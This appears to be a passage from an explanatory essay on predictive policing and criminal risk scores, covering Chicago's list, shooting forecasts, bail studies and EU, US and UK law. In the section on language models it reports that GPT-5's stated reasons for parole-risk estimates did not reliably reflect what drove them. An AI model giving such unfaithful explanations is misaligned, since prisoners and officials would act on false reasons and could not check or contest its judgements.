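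Equalising error rates would only redistribute these false positives. If the tool wrongly flagged 3% of people in one half of the city and 1% in the other, changing both rates to 2% would take about 500 harmless people off the list and add about 500 others, leaving the total at 1,998.

For half the flags to be correct, the tool would have to wrongly flag 0.08% of harmless people instead of 2%, a 25-fold reduction. The police could instead flag only the people with the very highest scores, but they would then miss most of the shooters. They could also predict something more common. About six in ten of the people COMPAS flagged in Broward County were rearrested, largely because rearrest for any offence is common there. But many of those offences are minor, which makes it harder to justify locking someone up to prevent them.

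Low base rates also make improvements sound bigger than they are. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, imagine a method that raises the number of future killers correctly identified in a list of 100,000 people from one to six. That is a 500% improvement, but police would still have to act on all 100,000 people to reach the six. In *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (2026), Cartwright reports that Michigan's prisons were due to start testing a new classification system on 1 December 2026, and that officials expect it to predict violence about 30% better. Officials didn't explain in the public announcement how they calculated this. If 10 in 100 prisoners classed as dangerous used to become violent, 30% better might mean 13 in 100, or it might mean something else. The difference matters because a prisoner's classification affects how freely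 he can move and whether he can take vocational courses.

### A test of Chicago's list

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of RAND evaluated the 2013 pilot of Chicago's Strategic Subject List. The first version of the model estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from only two inputs. These were the number of people arrested with that person who were later killed, and the number of people arrested with any of the person's co-arrestees who were later killed.

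Police staff reviewed the scores and put 426 people on the list. They left off some people with high scores, which made a comparison possible. The evaluators built a weighted comparison group from 17,754 other people with an arrest record and a link to a homicide victim. The group closely resembled the people on the list in age, arrest history and earlier contact with police. This design is weaker than a randomised trial, which the department had refused, because police staff may have chosen people using information that the evaluators couldn't see.

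Over the following year Chicago had 405 homicides, and three of the victims were on the list. People on the list were killed at 233 times the rate of residents with no criminal record, yet 99.3% of them survived the year. Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list was introduced, but the decline had already begun. When the evaluators repeated the analysis as if the list had been introduced in each of the six preceding months, they found an even bigger fall every time.

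Arrests for shootings did change. People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for one. This figure rests on nine arrests against five, so a few more or fewer would change it a great deal. Saunders and colleagues found little sign that the list had provoked violence. They thought it more likely that police searched the list for suspects after a shooting, which the department told them it did. If so, the list may have helped to solve some shootings, although the department had presented it as a way to prevent them.

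It may also have led police to the wrong people. *Patrolling the Future* (2020), a student thesis at Duke University, compared people eligible for the pilot list with similar people who weren't, and estimated that the eligible ones were 2.07 times as likely to be found not guilty of all charges. This could happen if police were more willing to arrest people on the list on weaker evidence. But this is a single student's estimate, and people with earlier drug arrests account for most of the effect, so it justifies further research and little more.

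In the pilot, district commanders got the list but no specific instructions about what to do with the names. The list didn't come up in more than two thirds of the 48 presentations that the evaluators observed at the department's crime meetings. Most districts told officers to visit the people on the list or to talk to them if they happened to see them. John Hollywood told ABC7 Chicago that, as one reviewer had put it, nobody should be surprised by poor results "if you just hand out a list".

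According to the BBC's *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago*, the police replied that the list's predictive power had since improved. The model's developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people in a later version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a very large improvement. But the later versions counted offenders as well as victims, and police identify offenders by arresting them. If officers were checking the list for suspects, some of the 29% may have been arrested because they were on it.

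### A much better forecast

The strongest evidence that anyone can forecast shootings also comes from Chicago. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 20 years of the city's police records to estimate who would be shot in the next 18 months. The researchers chose not to predict who would shoot, because fewer than one in ten non-fatal shootings in Chicago led to an arrest in the early 2010s. Police records do include most gunshot victims, because nearly all of them go to hospital and Illinois requires hospitals to report them.

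The researchers tested the model on a later period not used in training, which began in April 2018 and covered 327,181 people. Of the 500 people with the highest scores, 83 were shot, which is 16.6%, or 106 times the rate for the whole city. That is a strong result for such a rare event, but the other 417 weren't shot, and the 83 were only 2.0% of the city's 4,244 victims. A third of the victims had too little recent contact with police for the model to score them.

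| List | People on it | Correct | Wrong for each correct | Share of all victims or shooters found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool, shooters in a year | 2,078 | 80 | 25 | 80% |
| Chicago pilot, people killed in a year | 426 | 3 | 141 | 0.7% |
| Heller and colleagues, top 500, people shot in 18 months | 500 | 83 | 5 | 2.0% |
| The same model, top 4,244 | 4,244 | 488 | 8 | 11.5% |

The invented tool makes prediction look better than it is. The real model's flags are more often correct, but only because it flags so few of the people who will be shot. A more complicated method wouldn't obviously help much. When Heller and colleagues replaced their machine-learning model with ordinary regression on the same data, they found only 45 fewer victims among the top 4,244 people.

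This model comes close to what reformers of biased tools ask for. Its target is well measured, its scores are about right on average for black, white and Hispanic residents, and the people it predicts will be shot have almost the same mix of race, age and sex as the people who were. Heller and colleagues caution that this doesn't make it fair, since it may still rank individuals wrongly within a group. The model's main limits are that shootings are rare and that police records contain limited information, and neither is a form of bias.

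Heller and colleagues think there are legal, ethical and practical barriers to using such forecasts for law enforcement. They want agencies to use the forecasts to offer services instead. They calculate that a programme that halved the risk for those 500 people would be worth up to $190,900 per person.

Researchers have tested part of that condition. A closely related model helped to choose men for READI Chicago, a programme that offered an 18-month job with therapy and other support. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly chose which of 2,456 men to offer a place. The model, outreach workers or prison staff had referred them. The forecasts were good, since the men who weren't offered a place had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 people over 20 months. But the programme produced no statistically significant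 change in its main measure of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but the researchers examined so many outcomes that this could be chance.

Men referred by outreach workers did much better, with 79% fewer arrests and 43% fewer victimisations for shootings and homicides than similar men without a place. These reductions were mostly among men the model also scored as high risk. Perhaps the outreach workers could tell who was ready to accept help, which police records don't show. This is one subgroup in one trial, but the researchers had specified it in advance. The result suggests that a model's score and the judgement of someone who knows the neighbourhood may be useful together.

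### Why a correct prediction doesn't show that acting on it helps

A risk score estimates what will happen if officials carry on as usual, but whether they should act depends on how much acting would change the outcome. Suppose a home visit lowers one man's risk of violence from 40% to 39%, because no officer can settle the dispute behind it, and lowers another man's from 10% to 4%. An officer guided by the score would visit the first man, even though visiting 100 men like him would prevent one crime and visiting 100 men like the second would prevent six.

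Heller and colleagues accept this point but think forecasts are still necessary. Among people who are rarely shot, even an excellent programme prevents almost no shootings, and researchers would need an enormous trial to detect its effect. Accurate forecasts can therefore help find the people for whom a programme is worth testing, but researchers still have to test it.

Once police act on a system's predictions, its measured accuracy can be too low or too high. If a police visit prevents the predicted crime, the person counts as a false positive. If the visit only brings more attention from officers, that attention can lead to more recorded offences and make the forecast look correct. To separate these effects, an agency needs to compare the people it visited with similar people it left alone, because the share of forecasts that came true reflects both.

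Schools have the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a study suggesting that Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out had little or no effect on how pupils did. By contrast, an advising programme at Georgia State University that used data on students raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The trial tested the advising and the data together, so the gain would be hard to credit to a forecast alone.

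The harm from false positives also depends on what officials do with the names. Suppose that in the imaginary city, an offer of a job and counselling halved the risk of everyone on the list. The city would prevent 40 shootings by helping 2,078 people, or about 52 people per shooting prevented. Many voters would consider that money well spent. Jailing all 2,078 for the year might prevent all 80 shootings, but it would take about 26 years of jail time to prevent each one.

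### Forecasts of places

Police have run better trials of place-based prediction, because a computer can reassign a patrol box every day and nobody has to agree to be in the experiment. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, which PredPol's developers co-wrote, includes the Los Angeles trial that compared the algorithm's maps with analysts' maps. The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a crime analyst did. Patrols that used it cut crime by 7.4% on average, while patrols that used the analyst's maps had no statistically significant effect. This is weaker evidence for the algorithm than it sounds, because the analyst's maps may have had a smaller effect that did not reach significance.

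RAND tested forecasts of property crime in six police districts in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012, and they did no better than ordinary maps of past crime, according to The Journalist's Resource. Saunders and colleagues say the method may not have worked, the trial may have been too small, or some districts may not have carried out the plan.

In *The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 20 police districts to different responses to crime forecasts. In some districts, officers were only told which squares the software had chosen. Some had a marked car patrol those squares, others an unmarked car, and the rest carried on as before. With marked cars, property crime was 31% lower than expected, and 40% lower in the eight hours after the patrols. The other responses made no meaningful difference, although every district that used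 the software had the same kind of forecast. Even the marked-car result wasn't statistically significant, because squares that small have very few crimes, and the reduction was probably too small to show up in the figures for a whole district.

In 2023, The Markup examined 23,631 predictions that the company behind PredPol made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched crimes reported to the police, a success rate below half of one per cent. The police captain in charge said the force had hardly used the predictions.

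Software with a rate like that could still be useful, because each prediction covered one type of crime in a small box during a single shift, and few boxes have a burglary on any given evening. The rate is also close to what Jabri found in her study of a larger jurisdiction, where patrols prevented about three serious crimes for every 1,000 boxes. A patrol can be worth sending even if it almost never encounters a crime. But an officer who takes a box on the map as evidence that a crime is about to happen there will be wrong more than 99% of the time, and may stop somebody because of that mistake.

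The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* calls the results of predictive policing mixed and says hot spots policing, from which it developed, has one of the strongest evidence bases in criminology. This fits the Philadelphia result. Most of the benefit seems to come from putting visible officers in places with a lot of crime, and the algorithm has to improve on a decent map that the police already had.

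### Can scores beat judges?

The argument for risk scores is strongest in court. A judge at a bail hearing already has to guess whether the defendant will come back, missed court dates and rearrests are common enough to predict, and keeping a defendant in jail prevents a missed hearing.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied several hundred thousand arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and trained a model to predict missed court dates. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

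Comparing the model with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the fact that New York assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, and that some judges were more lenient than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the model to remove the riskiest until the release rate matched a stricter judge's, and found that the remaining defendants did better than those the stricter judge had released. They estimate that following the model could have cut missed court dates and other failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more failures, while also reducing racial disparities.

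Those are very large gains, and jailing two fifths fewer people would outweigh many of the objections in this debate. Researchers at UC Davis and the University of Missouri, Kansas City, similarly concluded that New York's parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without more arrests, according to UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023). They don't advocate replacing the board. Both estimates assume that officials would follow the model's recommendations.

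Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS scores with the predictions of people who had no legal training. They recruited a few hundred people online and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County. On average, the participants predicted rearrest correctly about 62% of the time. Pooling the answers of 20 people by majority vote raised accuracy to 67%, slightly above COMPAS's 65% on the same defendants.

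Sharad Goel, a computational social scientist then at Stanford, told Scientific American that his team was able to replicate this experiment. When the team added other tools and data sets and separated violent offences from the rest, the algorithms performed better than people. Route Fifty's *AI pulls ahead in recidivism prediction* (2020) reports that people did about as well as the algorithms when they had only a few facts about each defendant, but much worse when they had many. In some tests the tools were nearly 90% accurate, while people were right about 60% of the time.

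An accuracy figure like 90% needs to be compared with the base rate. In ProPublica's Broward data, police rearrested about 11% of defendants for a violent offence, so a tool that predicted no violent rearrests would be right 89% of the time without identifying anyone who was rearrested. The result for cases with many facts is more useful, because real case files are long and people seem to be distracted by details that an algorithm would weigh lightly.

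### What happens when judges get the scores

Judges who receive a score don't have to follow it, and studies of what they do are much less encouraging than the simulations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. Ninety per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overruled its recommendation, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less to striking facts about a case.

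Most judges in the study would have made fewer mistakes if they had trusted the score. But 10% noticed important things that the algorithm had missed, as defenders of individual justice hope judges will. To act on this finding, a court would have to know which judges are in that 10%, and it usually doesn't.

Virginia gave its judges risk scores when they sentenced people for non-violent offences. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

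They also found that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending. By the tool's standard, each of these decisions was a mistake. But the judges may have thought that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 35-year-old who did the same thing, a long-established principle in sentencing. This makes the large gains in the simulations harder to interpret, because the data look the same whether a judge who released a risky defendant misjudged the risk or judged it correctly and decided that something else mattered more.

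The most direct test is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a simple pretrial score based on nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record. The judge saw the score and a recommendation in roughly half of almost 1,900 cases, chosen by case number, and decided without them in the rest. Seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on whether defendants later missed court or were rearrested.

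In a follow-up, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used the same trial and found that the score alone would have done worse than the judge. This was mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who didn't need it, and it did so more often for non-white defendants. An open-source language model also did worse than the judge. The trial is small, covers one county and tests one rather crude tool, so it can't rule out that a model like the New York one would help. But it is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned whether a judge saw a score, and in that respect it deserves more weight than a simulation.

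Even a judge who predicted perfectly would prevent less crime than the predictions suggest. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who happened to get stricter or more lenient bail judges. Detention prevented crime while defendants were in jail but increased it afterwards, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Detained defendants were also less likely to have a formal job later. Even if a score correctly identifies someone who would offend before trial, detaining them might therefore only delay the offence while harming their job prospects.

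### Language models that read the whole file

A traditional tool cannot take into account the feud behind our invented defendant's three arrests, but a language model can read about it. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to estimate each prisoner's risk of rearrest. They compared these estimates with those of a conventional model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than the conventional model without being trained on arrest outcomes for the task.

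This result is surprising because decades of research have found that statistical tables beat expert judgement, and GPT-5 works more like the expert, basing its predictions on what the prisoner and the board said. The size of its lead is uncertain because there were only 113 transcripts. But the technology has improved quickly, and it would be unwise to argue against these systems on the grounds that they predict badly.

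Laqueur and Copus also found that the reasons GPT-5 gave did not reliably explain its predictions. A parole board might tell a prisoner that it denied him parole because he showed little remorse, when the prediction had followed from something else in the transcript. He could then spend two years working on the wrong thing. A points table like Burgess's is less accurate, but a prisoner can at least see where the points came from.

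In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a pilot study using invented cases, language models agreed with each other more than human experts did. They also gave consistently higher risk scores, relied more on facts about the past that a person can't change, and often recommended more intensive supervision. Because the cases were invented, nobody could check which scores were accurate. An agency that replaced its assessors with such a model could end up supervising more people without deciding to.

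### Is the alternative to a score just a hunch?

The main defence of risk scores is that without them, judges still have to guess quickly, with little information and sometimes with prejudice that nobody can audit. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without the software, which in bail hearings is the judge's own discretion. On this view, a critic has to show that the score is worse than the judge, not just that it makes mistakes.

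This argument is strong when applied to bail. The New York study and the research on overrides both suggest that many judges predict badly, and anyone who wants to abolish the scores should explain how bail would be decided without them.

The defence that predictions are better than human judgement is much weaker for police lists, because it assumes that officials will make the decision anyway. A judge has to decide whether to release a defendant, but nobody had to visit the families in Pasco County. If the sheriff had thrown away his list, his deputies could have stayed away and answered calls instead of choosing homes for 12,500 visits by hunch. The defence fails wherever the score creates the decision. Before Chicago's 2013 list existed, for example, police had no occasion to contact the 426 people on it as a group.

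Critics also reply that even courts have options besides a risk score or a judge's hunch. Liu and colleagues point out that officials often use predictions to ration something scarce, and that providing more of it might achieve more than rationing it better. They also warn that the effect of a score is hard to isolate when it is introduced alongside other reforms. In 2017, New Jersey both almost eliminated cash bail and began requiring judges to consider a risk score, so any later change in who went to jail could be due to either.

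Some alternatives don't require predictions about individuals. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, found that redesigning New York City's summons form cut missed court dates by 13%, and text message reminders cut them by 21%. The people studied were accused of low-level offences, so the effect may be smaller in serious cases. But a city can text everyone, because an unnecessary reminder does no harm. Chalfin and colleagues placed bright temporary lights at randomly chosen public housing developments in New York and estimated that this reduced serious outdoor crime at night by about 36%.

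Machine learning can also be used to check the conduct of the police. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi trained language models on 41,332 police stops that lawyers had reviewed, and the best model identified illegal stops from officers' written accounts with over 90% accuracy. On the 85% of cases where it was most confident, it was right 95% of the time. This method depends on officers describing stops honestly, and officers who know about it may learn what to write to avoid being flagged. But it would let a department check every stop, whereas today it can afford to have lawyers check only a few.

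The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024), written on behalf of American computing researchers, proposes a standard that both sides could use. Agencies should adopt such a tool only if it makes the justice system as a whole, including the people who read the scores, more accurate and fairer. The consortium notes that people usually overestimate the probability behind a label such as "high risk", so a well-calibrated tool can still lead to badly calibrated decisions.

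The evidence for police lists is poor. The one careful evaluation of a list in use found no drop in the number of victims, and the best forecast since then comes from researchers who don't want police to act on it. The evidence for bail scores is more mixed. A score might well help a court that now jails people carelessly and is willing to follow the score when it recommends release. Dane County's experience suggests that simply adding a score to the file changes very little. Reformers who want fewer people in jail could also change the rule directly, for example by requiring release for minor charges, which would work however accurate the predictions are.

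## Where has the law banned, limited or allowed scoring individuals?

The European Union forbids police to score people based on a profile alone, while Wisconsin's highest court lets judges consult scores as long as they also receive a list of warnings. Lawmakers and judges have addressed two different questions. One is whether a tool is fair and accurate enough to use, and a developer whose tool fails can repair it and try again. The other is whether officials may score people for a given purpose at all, and repairing the tool doesn't change the answer. One way to tell which question a law settles is to ask whether police could lawfully use a tool that treated every group equally.

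### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned selling, introducing or using an AI system that predicts whether a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on that person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example their behaviour, finances or movements. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, applying a profile built from other people's past crimes to a particular person counts as profiling that person. This is very close to how actuarial inference is defined, so ordinary risk scores are a form of profiling.

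According to the Act's preamble, the ban exists because authorities should judge people on what they have actually done, not on what an AI system predicts. The Commission also warns about bias, but removing it would not make a banned system lawful, because an unbiased score is still a prediction. The Commission notes that the EU's directive on the presumption of innocence protects people only once they are suspects or defendants. The AI Act applies earlier, when police may have put someone on a list without suspecting them of anything.

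Much depends on the word "solely". A police force could try to escape the ban by adding something trivial to the profile. The Commission says that any addition must be "real, substantial and meaningful", and suggests that it should normally consist of objective, verifiable facts that police already had. It gives three examples of systems that would probably be illegal:

- A police force predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.
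- A tax office looks for likely criminals among all taxpayers, using such things as dual nationality, place of birth and number of children.
- Police rate children's risk of future violence and theft partly by the risk levels of their siblings, friends and parents, then monitor them with extra checks.

The Act makes an exception for AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, if police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they have discussed buying guns in online chat groups, investigators may use AI to combine crime forecasts for places with number-plate records of the suspects' cars. An officer's signature would not be enough without such facts.

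The Commission reads this exception broadly. It would let a judge at a pretrial detention hearing use a tool trained on similar people's criminal histories, age groups, incomes and employment. It would also allow a score for a prisoner seeking early release, if the score only supports a human assessment of past offences and progress towards rehabilitation. In both cases the facts concern an old or alleged crime, but the prediction concerns a new one. So in practice, a charge or conviction allows a person to be scored. This fits the view that people can, by their own conduct, lose their claim to be presumed law-abiding, but not Jorgensen's view, which protects convicted people too.

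The Act also allows police to forecast where crime will happen, but a system that profiles a person using their neighbourhood's risk score counts as person-based. Tax officials may score companies, and authorities may predict administrative offences such as minor traffic violations. The Act covers only AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Pasco County's spreadsheet would probably have fallen outside the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes systems used only for national security, and that the Commission never explains where national security ends and law enforcement begins.

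### Two people on either side of the line

Suppose police in a European city buy software that scores every adult resident by age, address, debts and relatives' criminal records. It gives a 19-year-old shop assistant with no record a score of 30%. An officer reads her file, agrees that she looks like a risk, and visits her at home. The visit is almost certainly illegal because, although an officer reviewed the case, nothing in the file links her to a crime. Equalising the software's error rates across every group in the city would not change that.

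Suppose police find stolen jewellery in the car of the invented man whose three arrests came from a feud and whose score is 24%. They charge him with burglary, and the judge at his bail hearing looks at his score. This would be lawful, because the Commission's example of a detention hearing is very similar. His score is lower than the shop assistant's, but officials may use his and not hers because only his case includes evidence of a crime. The court's tool could be less fair to minorities than the police software and still fall outside the ban.

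The ban is harder to apply if a court acquits him and, six months later, police run the same formula on everyone with an arrest record and visit those who score above 20%. The police could argue that the score goes beyond profiling because arrests are verifiable facts. I think that argument should fail, since the preamble refers to reasonable suspicion, and three old arrests over a feud don't connect him to any current crime. But the Commission does accept past offences as a basis for scoring prisoners, which gives the police some support. Chicago's list worked roughly this way, so the ban is least certain for the kind of system that critics cite most often.

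The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The court's closest ruling, in 2022, concerned software that checks air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism or serious crime. The court required officials to review every match individually, using objective criteria, but let the screening continue.

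Regulators have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025. About a year after the guidelines came out, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that nobody had announced any action under Article 5. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). Each member state decides to what extent it will fine its own public authorities, so a police force may face smaller fines than its supplier.

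### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it rolled back nothing already in force, so the ban on predicting crime from profiles still stands.

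The amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the rules for predictive tools that remain lawful. The Act classifies AI that police use to assess someone's risk of offending as "high-risk", a legal category unrelated to the person's score. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and design for human oversight, and the agencies that use them also have duties. The National Law Review reports that the starting date for law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the requirements and obligations in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The official reason is that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements weren't ready.

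The EU amendment delays the main duties by 16 months. Until they apply, the man with the 24% score can't rely on them at his bail hearing, though data protection law and criminal procedure still protect him. The amendment also makes lawful tools easier to check, by letting agencies that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

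A Dutch case shows why those duties are needed. The probation service used a reoffending score called OxRec about 44,000 times a year. The Commission's guidelines cite a study of OxRec when describing the opportunities that crime prediction offers the authorities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that OxRec relied on outdated data, broke privacy law and misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases. The justice ministry told the service to adjust the algorithm or stop using it. The instruction concerned the tool's quality, so the service could keep using a repaired version.

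### Wisconsin allows scores with warnings

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the six-year sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen his COMPAS risk scores. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose weights were secret, that a score based on group data had denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS wrongly considered his sex. The court replied that he could check his answers and the public records used for the scores, and that considering sex made the predictions more accurate. It took the argument about group data more seriously, saying that a sentence based on the score alone might well have been unlawful, but it found that his judge had other reasons and would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

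The court ruled that in future cases judges may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and must give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score. They may consider it when deciding whether a low-risk offender could avoid prison, or whether someone can live safely under supervision. This distinction is hard to apply, because a judge who decides that someone can't live safely under supervision has usually decided to imprison them.

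In Wisconsin, any report containing a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings that the company keeps its method secret, that studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders, that nobody had yet validated it on the state's population, and that its developers didn't design it for sentencing. The company could in principle fix most of these problems by publishing the weights and testing the tool properly. But the court also requires a warning that scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals, and no improvement to COMPAS could change that. The court accepted this fact, on which the objection to actuarial inference rests, and concluded that judges should be told about it.

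The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. The Wisconsin ruling binds only that state's courts, but it is the best-known American decision on risk scores at sentencing.

### Germany asks what danger police are facing

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a broader kind of software in February 2023. Police laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowed automated analysis that linked information from separate databases, and Hesse already had such a system, built on a Palantir platform. Police files contain many people who are not suspects, such as witnesses and people who reported a crime, and the software could draw them into an investigation of someone else. The court held that both laws violated people's right to decide how others use their personal data. It struck down Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

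The court did not forbid automated analysis, but it held that police need stronger grounds the more deeply the software intrudes. The most intrusive kinds require a sufficiently specific danger to something as important as life or liberty, not just a general wish to prevent crime. The court considered software especially intrusive when it assesses how dangerous people are, and it wanted special safeguards for self-learning systems.

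Under this ruling, police could not run everyone in their files through such software just to see who looked most dangerous, but they might be able to use it after a credible threat against a school. Equal error rates would not make the general search lawful. Unlike the AI Act's limits, the ruling's limits depend on the danger police already know about and how intrusive the software is, whether or not the software counts as AI.

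### City bans in the United States

Santa Cruz, California, was an early user of PredPol's crime maps. In June 2020 it became the first American city to ban predictive policing, and the ban covered forecasts about places as well as people. New Orleans followed that December, and Oakland soon afterwards.

Santa Cruz's ban on predictive policing has an exception. The city council can approve a system if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology, that it protects civil rights and that it won't perpetuate bias. As written, the ordinance sets a very demanding test for predictive policing tools rather than ruling them out entirely.

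A city ordinance binds only the city's own departments. Santa Cruz banned its police from patrolling by PredPol's forecasts of places, but it can't stop a county court from giving a bail score to someone they arrest. The EU allows both the forecasts and the bail scores. Its choice of what to ban seems easier to defend, since the trial evidence is better for forecasts of places than for lists of people.

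### The ban that Britain's Parliament didn't pass

In June 2025, while Britain's Parliament was considering the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, Green MP Siân Berry put forward a similar proposal as an amendment, new clause 30, which eight other MPs sponsored. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing* reports that it would have prohibited police in England and Wales from predicting offences by profiling people or assessing their characteristics, "including the person's location, or past criminal behaviour".

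This wording closely follows a version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in 2023. The word "solely" and the exception for objective facts entered the EU's text later, during negotiations with national governments. Berry's clause had neither, so it would have applied to the police who visited the invented man after his acquittal, and they could not have used a record of arrests as a defence.

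Berry told the Commons that police data would always be flawed, so predictions would fall on communities that police had already watched too closely. Beyond accuracy and bias, she objected that predictive policing tools infringe the right to privacy and the presumption of innocence. The debate left little time to examine the idea, because the chair had just cut speeches to four minutes and Berry had several other proposals to cover (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The bill became law without a ban.

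| Measure | Forecasts of places | Scores for people not charged with anything | Scores for defendants or prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | Allowed | Banned if based solely on profiling | Allowed, with most duties starting in December 2027 |
| *State v. Loomis* | Not at issue | Not at issue | Allowed at sentencing, with warnings |
| Santa Cruz ordinance | Banned unless the council approves | Banned unless the council approves | Outside the city's control |
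| New clause 30 (never enacted) | Unclear | Banned for police | Banned for police |

Britain has loosened a related rule that barred police from making solely automated decisions about people unless a law required or authorised them. More than 30 civil society groups warned in March 2025 that the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act would allow such decisions wherever police weren't using specially protected data. Computer Weekly reports that the groups feared police could then make automated decisions based on someone's postcode or even regional accent.

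### What the new British watchdog will oversee

On 4 November 2026 the government announced a different approach in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A new independent watchdog will oversee police use of "current and future technologies". It will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, and police technologies will need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The government promises a specific law only for facial recognition, and the announcement doesn't mention predictive policing.

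Whether the watchdog will oversee risk scores is uncertain. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government's response to its consultation, describes a framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies". A score calculated from arrest records is hard to call similar, because it uses no camera or body measurements. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, had asked the government to define the framework by purpose, so that it would cover any police tool that profiles individuals or groups.

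Parliament could still extend the law to risk scores. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, calls it essential that Parliament can add technologies later, and says he is waiting for the details in a Police Reform Bill. He also asks who will decide whether a particular use of technology works and is acceptable. A watchdog limited to checking accuracy and bias could approve a well-tested list of likely offenders, while one that may also judge acceptability could refuse the list however well it performed.

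### Campaigners divide over a ban

Liberty, a British civil liberties group, has changed its demands. In 2019 its report *Policing by Machine* called on police forces to stop using both predictive maps and programmes that assess individuals' risk. Its 2026 petition, *Demand Limits on Police AI*, calls for independent testing before and during use, clear limits on data, a named person accountable for each decision, and a regulator. It seeks a ban only on systems "found to be unsafe or discriminatory". The petition's terms could therefore allow a fair and reliable tool for scoring individuals, which the 2019 demand would have ruled out.

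Liberty may have changed its tactics more than its views. The government was writing rules for police technology, and a group that demanded abolition might have had less influence over them. Liberty still calls predictive policing algorithms discriminatory, so it may expect few of them to pass testing. Some of its new demands would also help people whom a ban on biased tools would not protect. For example, it wants everyone affected by an AI-assisted decision to know about it and to get enough information to challenge it, which would have helped Glenn Rodríguez in New York.

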